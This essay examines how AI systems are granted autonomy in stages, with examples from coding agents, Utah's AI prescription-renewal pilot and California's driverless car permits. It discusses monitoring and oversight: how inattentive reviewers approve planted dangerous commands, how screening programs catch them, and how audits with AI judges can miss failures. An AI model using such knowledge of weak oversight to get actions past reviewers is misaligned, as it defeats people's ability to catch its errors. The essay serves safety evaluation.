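Suppose a shop's model has long advised clerks on refunds, and the shop now wants it to issue them by itself. Even if nearly all the past refunds went well, they resulted from the joint performance of the model and the clerks, so the record doesn't show that the model no longer needs the clerks. In *From Proposal to Execution*, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026) model such arrangements in three stages: one party proposes an action, another evaluates it, and the evaluation determines what happens.

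Suppose the model is wrong in 4% of cases and the clerks fix three quarters of its errors, so only 1% of refunds go wrong. If the shop removes the clerks because of that 1%, failures rise to 4% even though the model hasn't changed. To avoid this mistake, the shop can log each recommendation before a clerk reviews it and count the model's own errors.

### How much do people repair?

Records of coding agents suggest that people often correct the agents' work. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with agents. Developers interrupted the agent Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work after about 46% of prompts. Only 59% of the code agents wrote ended up in the saved version of the project, and developers deleted about 30% of it. Anyone who judged the agents by the finished projects would not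 see the deleted code. Some of that code was probably fine, since developers also delete code when they change their minds.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something an agent had done. Only 9% of the episodes had a resolution visible in the logs, and in 91% of those resolved episodes the developer had to correct the agent explicitly. That share is high partly because the method leaves out any mistake that an agent fixed before the developer complained.

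Agents also seem to leave more security flaws in finished code when people contribute less. When agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code, Baumann and colleagues found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. But developers who leave nearly everything to an agent may work on different projects or care less about security.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

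Logging the model's recommendations doesn't help if nobody can tell how they would have turned out. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) point out that people's decisions often determine which outcomes get recorded. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Likewise, if a developer rejects an agent's command, nobody finds out what the command would have done.

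D'Amour (2025) encountered this problem at a company that made small loans (*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*). Suppose a model recommends approving 500 loans. Loan officers approve 400 of them, and 20 of those borrowers default, a rate of 5%. Nobody knows whether the other 100 applicants would have repaid. The default rate for all 500 would have been 4% (20 out of 500) if those applicants had all repaid, and 24% (120 out of 500) if they had all defaulted. The true rate is probably above 5%, because the officers may have turned those people down over something the model couldn't see, such as an evasive answer in an interview.

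The lender can narrow this range by comparing officers, since the most lenient ones reveal the outcomes of more applicants. It can get a single figure if it assumes that officers chose more or less at random among applicants with the same recorded details. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on a similar assumption for its exact results. Such an assumption fails if the officers know something relevant that was not recorded.

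A randomised trial in Wisconsin shows that judges advised by a formula can make fewer errors than the formula would alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied a formula that uses a defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without payment. Judges saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen set of cases. They departed from it in about a quarter of those cases, and their error rate was the same as without it. The formula alone would have made more errors than the judges in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, and it tended to recommend cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A court that saw only that decisions were no worse with the formula might have wrongly concluded that the formula could replace the judge.

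### What approval shows

A shop clerk's approval is weak evidence that the model was right, because people approve much more than they check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act, such as by running a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents.

Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the 97% alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects.

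If reviewers are this inattentive, their approval is almost no evidence that a command is safe. Suppose 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and reviewers approve all the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. About 0.87% of the approved commands are then dangerous, only slightly less than the 1% before review.

People also change how they approve actions as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch for trouble. Fewer refusals may therefore mean only that users receive fewer requests. Users who had bad experiences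 may also have left before their 750th session, which would make the remaining users look more trusting.

Removing a reviewer who catches very little does little harm, and an automatic check may catch more. Anthropic found that its program for screening commands blocked 89% of the dangerous commands it had shown to the testers. The company published this result to explain why it was making the program the default, so independent tests would be useful. The result supports replacing a weak check with a better one, but not removing checks because the weak one found nothing.

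### What a thousand flawless recommendations can establish

Suppose now that the shop has avoided all these problems. Experts checked 1,000 of the model's recommendations and found no errors. If the model's error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

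The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 flawless recommendations, the bound is 0.3%, which is an excellent record for an adviser. But if each run of the job needs 20 unreviewed actions, an error rate of 0.3% per action would lead to errors in about 6% of runs (1 − 0.997²⁰).

Even this assumes that the model errs no more often when it acts than when it advises, which the matched comparisons contradict. It also assumes that the model faces the same situations when it acts, but its own actions can create new ones.

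Researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial has suffered a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups of patients. If only 30 of the shop's 1,000 cases involved a foreign currency, the bound for foreign-currency refunds is about 10%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If a checker notices each error with probability d, the upper bound on the error rate becomes 3/(nd). If the people checking the 1,000 recommendations caught only 13.6% of errors, the same share of dangerous commands that the testers caught, the bound would rise from 0.3% to 2.2%, and up to 36% of 20-action runs could contain an error.

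A few observed errors also raise the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that establishing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 test runs of a simulated robot if none fails, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance, or use a method that allows for repeated checking. Suppose a company lets a model act on its own after 1,000 flawless recommendations in a row, and restarts the count after each error. A model with an error rate of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but it is certain to pass eventually if the company keeps testing it.

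### Rare errors and severe errors

An error that happens once in 10,000 actions has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing in a record of 1,000. If each such error costs a million dollars, the average cost is $100 per action, which is more than many refunds are worth. The shop would need about 30,000 flawless trials to show with 95% confidence that the error happens no more than once in 10,000 actions.

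Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an occasional catastrophe. They cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. An airline relying only on its flight record would need about three billion hours without such a failure to show that it meets this target.

Ordinary records contain few irreversible actions, which are the ones that matter most. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, a record of 1,000 actions without an error would include about eight irreversible ones. The approximation 3/n is inaccurate for so few actions, but the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 31% on their error rate.

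New kinds of failure also keep appearing for a long time. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed a bound on the chance that the next session contains a type of failure that testers haven't yet seen. The bound stays valid even if a developer checks it after every session. Li, Hays and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 of the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues had collected, and found 538 types of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10%. The result depends on how finely the failures are sorted, and the method treats a trivial new failure the same as a disastrous one.

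### Updates to the model or harness

A statistical bound applies only to the system that produced the record. Changing the model, its instructions or its tools can introduce errors that the old version never made, even if the change is an improvement overall. Anthropic improved a screening program after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with simulated attacks. On new attacks, the improved version caught about half of those the old version missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version caught.

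Evidence can go out of date quickly. The same report compares Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, using the versions available on July 17, 2026. By the time Anthropic published the comparison on August 7, OpenAI had released a new version of the feature that reviews Codex's actions.

An old record can still supply test cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) takes recent conversations with real users, cuts each one off and has the new model write the next response. The results give an estimate of how often the new model will misbehave, which researchers can check against its behaviour after release. A shop could do the same with old refund cases before each update. But replaying one response doesn't show what the customer or the payment system would have done next.

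### Better evidence than a log of advice

Several kinds of trial can provide what a log of advice lacks.

| Trial | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode: the model records what it would do while clerks do the work | Its unedited choices on current cases | The results of its own actions |
| Sandboxed execution: the model acts in a copy of the shop's systems | Whether it can finish the job and recover from mistakes | Real customers, and anything absent from the copy |
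| Reversible actions: the model acts for real, but the shop can undo the result | Real consequences at limited cost | Its behaviour when an action is final |
| Random audits: experts check a random sample of cases | Errors that clerks and customers overlooked | Most very rare errors |
| Repeated runs: the model does the same task several times | Whether a success was partly luck | Situations outside the test set |

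In shadow mode, the clerks don't see the model's choices, so they can't be influenced by them or correct the model's errors before anyone counts them. But when the model and the clerk disagree, the shop still sees only what happened after the clerk's choice. D'Amour explains that such data can only put limits on how well a system would have done by itself. If the shop scores the model by its agreement with clerks, it will also count the model as wrong when the clerk made the mistake.

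Shadow mode is also an open-loop test. If the model would have opened the wrong customer's account, the next log entry still starts from the account the clerk opened.

In a sandbox, the shop can let the model make mistakes and see what follows. It can also include as many dangerous cases as it wants, such as hundreds of attempts to send money to a closed account, where an ordinary log might have none. But a sandbox is less realistic. Simulated customers, for example, tend to be more cooperative than real people. A trial with reversible actions uses real customers, but someone has to notice an error in time to undo it.

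Audits have to be random because people already find the errors that look suspicious. An AI judge can check the remaining cases with less effort, but Li and colleagues show that their guarantee then holds only if every real failure has some chance of a thorough check. Otherwise the judge could miss the same kind of failure indefinitely. One of their methods for combining an AI judge with random audits cut the number of thorough checks from 3,045 to 896, but the agent had to complete 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

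An audit can also fill in some missing outcomes. A lender could approve a small random sample of the loans its officers would have rejected and see who repays. Courts and hospitals would find this much harder to justify, because the people in the sample could be harmed or harm others.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues propose several measures based on repeated runs. If an agent succeeds on a task in a share p of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, and 0.36 if it succeeds in four. Consistent failure scores well because a shop can have a clerk handle the tasks that the agent always fails.

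They also tested agents under changed conditions, for example by making tools fail 20% of the time, rearranging the data that tools returned and rewording the instructions. Most models still performed well with broken tools and rearranged data, but many had more trouble with reworded instructions, even though the meaning was the same. This weakness would show up in a log of advice only if clerks happened to phrase similar requests differently.

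Two further measures concern the agent's confidence. Calibration is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate, and discrimination is whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. A model that reports 90% confidence on every refund and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help choose which refunds to send to a clerk because it is the same for all of them.

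Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the customer-service tasks of *τ-bench* but not on GAIA's research questions, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The newest models broke fewer rules on *τ-bench*, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

A shop could let a model with good discrimination issue refunds when its confidence is high and pass the rest to clerks. But Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence only after it had finished the task, so the shop would need to test separately whether the model can flag a doubtful refund before it sends the money.

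## How is autonomy granted in stages, and on what evidence?

Staged autonomy means expanding what a system may do without approval step by step, as evidence about it accumulates. For example, a shop could let its model issue refunds of up to $20 without approval, while larger ones still need approval, and raise the limit if the small refunds go well. Published schemes differ most in the evidence they require before giving a system more autonomy.

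### Levels based on the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developer designed it to work without its user. It names five levels after the role the user still plays. The table applies these levels to the shop.

| Level | User's role | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Handles the complaint and asks the agent for help when she wants it |
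| 2 | Collaborator | Divides the work with the agent and can take over its share |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback while the agent plans and does the work |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can switch the agent off |

The level is a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. A very capable agent can still ask before every refund.

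Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government agency or METR, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent and evidence of how it behaves, and the outside body would run its own tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, its tools or its surroundings.

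A certificate would show only that the agent stays at or below its autonomy level, for example by stopping to ask before a large refund, and not that its refunds are correct.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a test that does measure success. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and counts as level 5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. If it falls short, a user approves or rejects its actions, then gives more help in each round until the agent reaches the threshold. The evidence therefore comes from how the agent acts, starting with the least supervision. But with a threshold of 95%, an agent could reach level 5 even if the other 5% of its attempts ended in disaster, so the test would need a separate rule about how severe failures can be. Feng and colleagues haven't tried out the test or the certificates.

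### Capability and permission

Severity matters much more in a scheme from the oil company ExxonMobil. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates each system twice, for what it can do and for what the company allows it to do. The five levels of permission are single tasks that a person starts (A1), advice (A2), supervised action (A3), pursuing a goal without step-by-step approval (A4), and running operations within a set policy (A5).

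A system's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. The company then assesses whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and lowers the level if it isn't. At A3, each action needs a person's approval, a way to undo it or another way to limit the damage. At A4, the system may take irreversible actions without a person's approval.

ExxonMobil has applied this approach to two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can operate at A4, but the company keeps it at A3 because a badly chosen repair job can corrupt other data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

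Zheng and colleagues expect some of the second system's tasks to move to higher levels of autonomy as automatic checks improve, provided the actions are reversible. A company can therefore give a system more autonomy because its surroundings have become safer, even if the system's error rate stays the same. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often either system makes mistakes, so their examples show that a company can use the scheme but not that it prevents accidents.

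### Promotion one skill at a time

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an explicit formula for promoting an agent and applies it to each skill separately. For each skill, the agent first observes, then drafts in a sandbox, then proposes outputs for a person to approve, and finally acts by itself under monitoring. An agent might therefore issue refunds by itself while a clerk still approves its letters.

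The formula relies on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct. To leave the sandbox or to start acting alone, an agent has to meet these conditions:

1. Its correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier.
2. Its correction rate is at or below a fixed limit.
3. If an automatic quality scorer is available, enough of its outputs pass.
4. A person authorises the promotion.

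Demotion needs no authorisation. It happens automatically if the correction rate climbs too high or the requests become too unfamiliar.

Suppose the limit is 2% and each batch contains 100 outputs. An agent that needed 8, 6, 3 and then 2 corrections would qualify after the fourth batch. An agent that never needed a correction would not qualify, because its number of corrections would not fall from one batch to the next. A trial of the promotion rule would reveal this kind of problem, which would be easy to fix.

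Inattentive reviewers are a harder problem. Suppose the agent's error rate stays at 10%. A reviewer who catches half of the errors corrects 5% of outputs. If she gets tired and catches only 15% of them, the correction rate falls to 1.5%, and the agent meets the first two conditions without having improved. To detect this, Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors. If the reviewer catches 15% of the planted errors, the shop can estimate the agent's true error rate as 1.5% divided by 0.15, or 10%, provided the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

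The last promotion allows an agent to act alone. The evidence for it comes from the agent's good advice, in the form of outputs that a person approved before they took effect.

Weber and Taneja's pilot tested only how to measure answer quality and restore it when the topic changes; no agent was promoted or demoted. Each part used 40 to 60 prompts, with one AI model grading another. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after the system received material on an expert's methods. It fell to 0.930 on new topics and recovered when the system switched to another way of producing answers.

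*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also makes promotion depend on "demonstrated reliability". It illustrates its four stages with an agent that answers customers' emails, but doesn't present the example as a trial.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service from the company Doctronic. It covers about 190 medicines and charges $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). State officials waived the rules that would have blocked the service, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

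The system checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health, and decides whether to renew. If it finds a warning sign, it passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026) sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
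| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The draft counts patients across the whole system, but Nonalgorithmic reports that patients are counted separately for each group of medicines. Separate counts make sense because good decisions about blood pressure pills are weak evidence that the system will make good decisions about antidepressants.

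The evidence changes from phase to phase. To get into the pilot, Doctronic cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. That study tested advice, and in urgent care rather than renewals. In phase 1, the system still only advises, since a doctor decides whether the renewal goes out. But this phase is a better test than most tests of advice because the system has to collect the patient's history itself. Phase 2 tests action, because the system issues renewals itself and a doctor checks them soon afterwards. By phase 3, the monthly review has at least a 90% chance of missing a wrong renewal.

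A reviewing doctor who sees only what the system collected may not notice that a patient left something out. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to patients' existing health records.

The draft lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not the scores it needs to advance to the next phase. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) says only that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase 1. Even with no errors in 250 renewals, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 1.2%, by the 3/n rule.

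The rules take severity into account by barring the system from starting a new medicine, changing a dose or renewing a controlled drug. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot also excludes higher-risk medicines and those that need regular laboratory monitoring. Yet the draft's list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, as well as levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors usually monitor with blood tests.

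About three months in, the pilot was still in phase 1 and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic reported disagreements with doctors and rated their risk as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone trying to trick the system might exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

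The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January through September, according to figures Nonalgorithmic cites from the radio station KUER. The low completion rate may reflect sensible caution, but it also means the record may consist mostly of easy cases. Doctronic says its AI agrees with doctors 97% of the time and has caused no adverse events. The reviewing doctors work with Doctronic, so an independent check would be more convincing.

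In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It argued that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Agreement between the AI and a doctor who reviews the same renewal request doesn't fully resolve this objection, because a doctor who saw the patient might have changed the treatment. News From The States reported that the state refused because doctors were still approving every renewal. In October, Utah signed further agreements with health systems to test AI tools, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

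### Self-driving cars in California

California permits self-driving cars in stages, none of which requires a record of good advice from the system. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a trained driver ready to take over, another for testing with nobody at the wheel, and a third for public use. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. Companies advance on the basis of supervised driving and then unsupervised driving, although they themselves certify much of what they submit.

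The permits can limit how much harm a car can do by restricting where, when and how fast it drives. In 2021, for example, the department allowed the company Cruise to offer a service in parts of San Francisco at up to 30 miles per hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

The state can also move a company back to an earlier stage. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally sensible after a collision, but not when a person is under the car. Later that month, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver.

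Suspending a permit after a crash can prevent another but doesn't reverse the harm already done. The state also has to decide on permits long before test driving can show how often fatal crashes happen. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.2 people per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher.

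### Permission modes in a coding agent

Anthropic's Claude Code lets users choose how much the agent may do. In plan mode, it reads the code and proposes changes without making them. In another mode, it asks before each edit and before most commands. In a third, it edits files without asking but still asks before most commands. In auto mode, now the default, a program screens the agent's actions and blocks some of them. Users can also switch off nearly all the checks, which Anthropic recommends only in an isolated environment.

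The product requires no evidence of the agent's performance for any of these modes, so a new user can choose the most permissive one on the first day. Experienced users who let the agent run without manual approval may be relying on plans they liked, or on its supervised or unsupervised work.

Anthropic justified making auto mode the default with evidence about its screening program rather than the agent. The program caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than the testers did.

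Here, an agent's autonomy depends on how much harm each action could do. An agent in auto mode can run a harmless test without asking, while the screening program may block a command that would delete a database. Reversibility depends partly on the user. A programmer who saves every version of the code can easily undo a bad edit but may have no way to recover data that the agent deleted elsewhere.

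### Willingness to delegate

People seem to treat advice and action differently even when the task is the same. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people in the United States and Britain read advice from three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas. For each of six new tasks, such as replying to an apology, giving money to charity and screening job candidates, they then chose which adviser they would consult and which they would let act for them. They could answer "none" to either question.

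People declined all three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult and 38% of choices about whom to let act, a difference of 26 percentage points (95% confidence interval 20 to 32). They declined to let an adviser act about equally often for personal messages (37%) and for decisions that affected others (40%). They declined 27% of the time when an adviser would draft a message for them to review, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the tasks were different.

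The choices were hypothetical, and real consequences might have made people more cautious. The results also don't show why people declined. Some may have doubted that a good adviser would act well, while others may have wanted to write their own apology. Still, participants agreed to let an adviser act in 62% of cases after seeing only its advice.

### Should a system have to advise first?

Many of these schemes start by having the model give advice because that seems safest. Whether they should start this way depends on what the advice is meant to prove and who would be harmed by a mistake.

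Someone who wants each stage of autonomy to be justified by evidence from that stage would accept good advice as a reason to allow supervised action, but not to remove supervision. Before removing it, the shop would want a record of refunds that the model issued and a clerk checked afterwards. Some extrapolation is unavoidable, because a system has no record of unsupervised action until it first acts unsupervised. The main drawback is delay. The drug list in Utah's draft agreement has nine classes. If each class needed its own 1,250 reviewed requests, the 11,250 reviews would take more than three and a half years at the pace of the pilot's first nine months, and the agreement lasts for 12 months. Reviewers may also stop paying attention over a long review period.

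The case for going straight to bounded action is that advice tests the wrong skill. In SafeActBench, models that correctly judged at least 95% of cases carried out only about half of them or fewer. In phone support, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better when they controlled the phone than when they guided a customer. Months of advice could therefore overstate or understate how well a model would act. A shop could instead test the model in a sandbox, then let it issue small refunds that the shop can cancel within a day.

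But some of the model's mistakes then affect customers from the start, and someone has to notice each mistake before the day is over. The model's record on small refunds may also reveal little about how it would handle large ones, which attract more determined fraud. And some actions can do serious harm even on a small scale, such as giving a patient the wrong drug for a day.

Where errors are grave, people may want to keep the decision for themselves, as the medical board does. A simple calculation shows when a human check is worth having. Let e be the chance that the system is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the harm that an error does, and c the cost of a review. The check is worthwhile if

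e × d × L > c.

Suppose a system errs 2% of the time, a reviewer catches half of the errors, and each review costs $2. If an error costs $50, a review prevents only 50 cents of harm on average, which is less than it costs. If an error costs $10,000, a review prevents $100 of harm on average. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, would prevent about $27 of harm per review. But that reviewer would still miss errors in about 1.7% of all cases, so human review alone doesn't make grave errors rare.

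In medicine, waiting for a doctor's review can itself harm patients. Medical Economics quotes a warning that patients may skip doses of blood pressure medicine, and so risk a stroke, if they run out weeks before a doctor can see them. According to Utah's draft agreement, all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least some areas. For a low-risk medicine, requiring a doctor's approval could do more harm than it prevents. A state could therefore let the system renew an allergy spray by itself but have a doctor decide about a blood thinner, even if both are on the same list.
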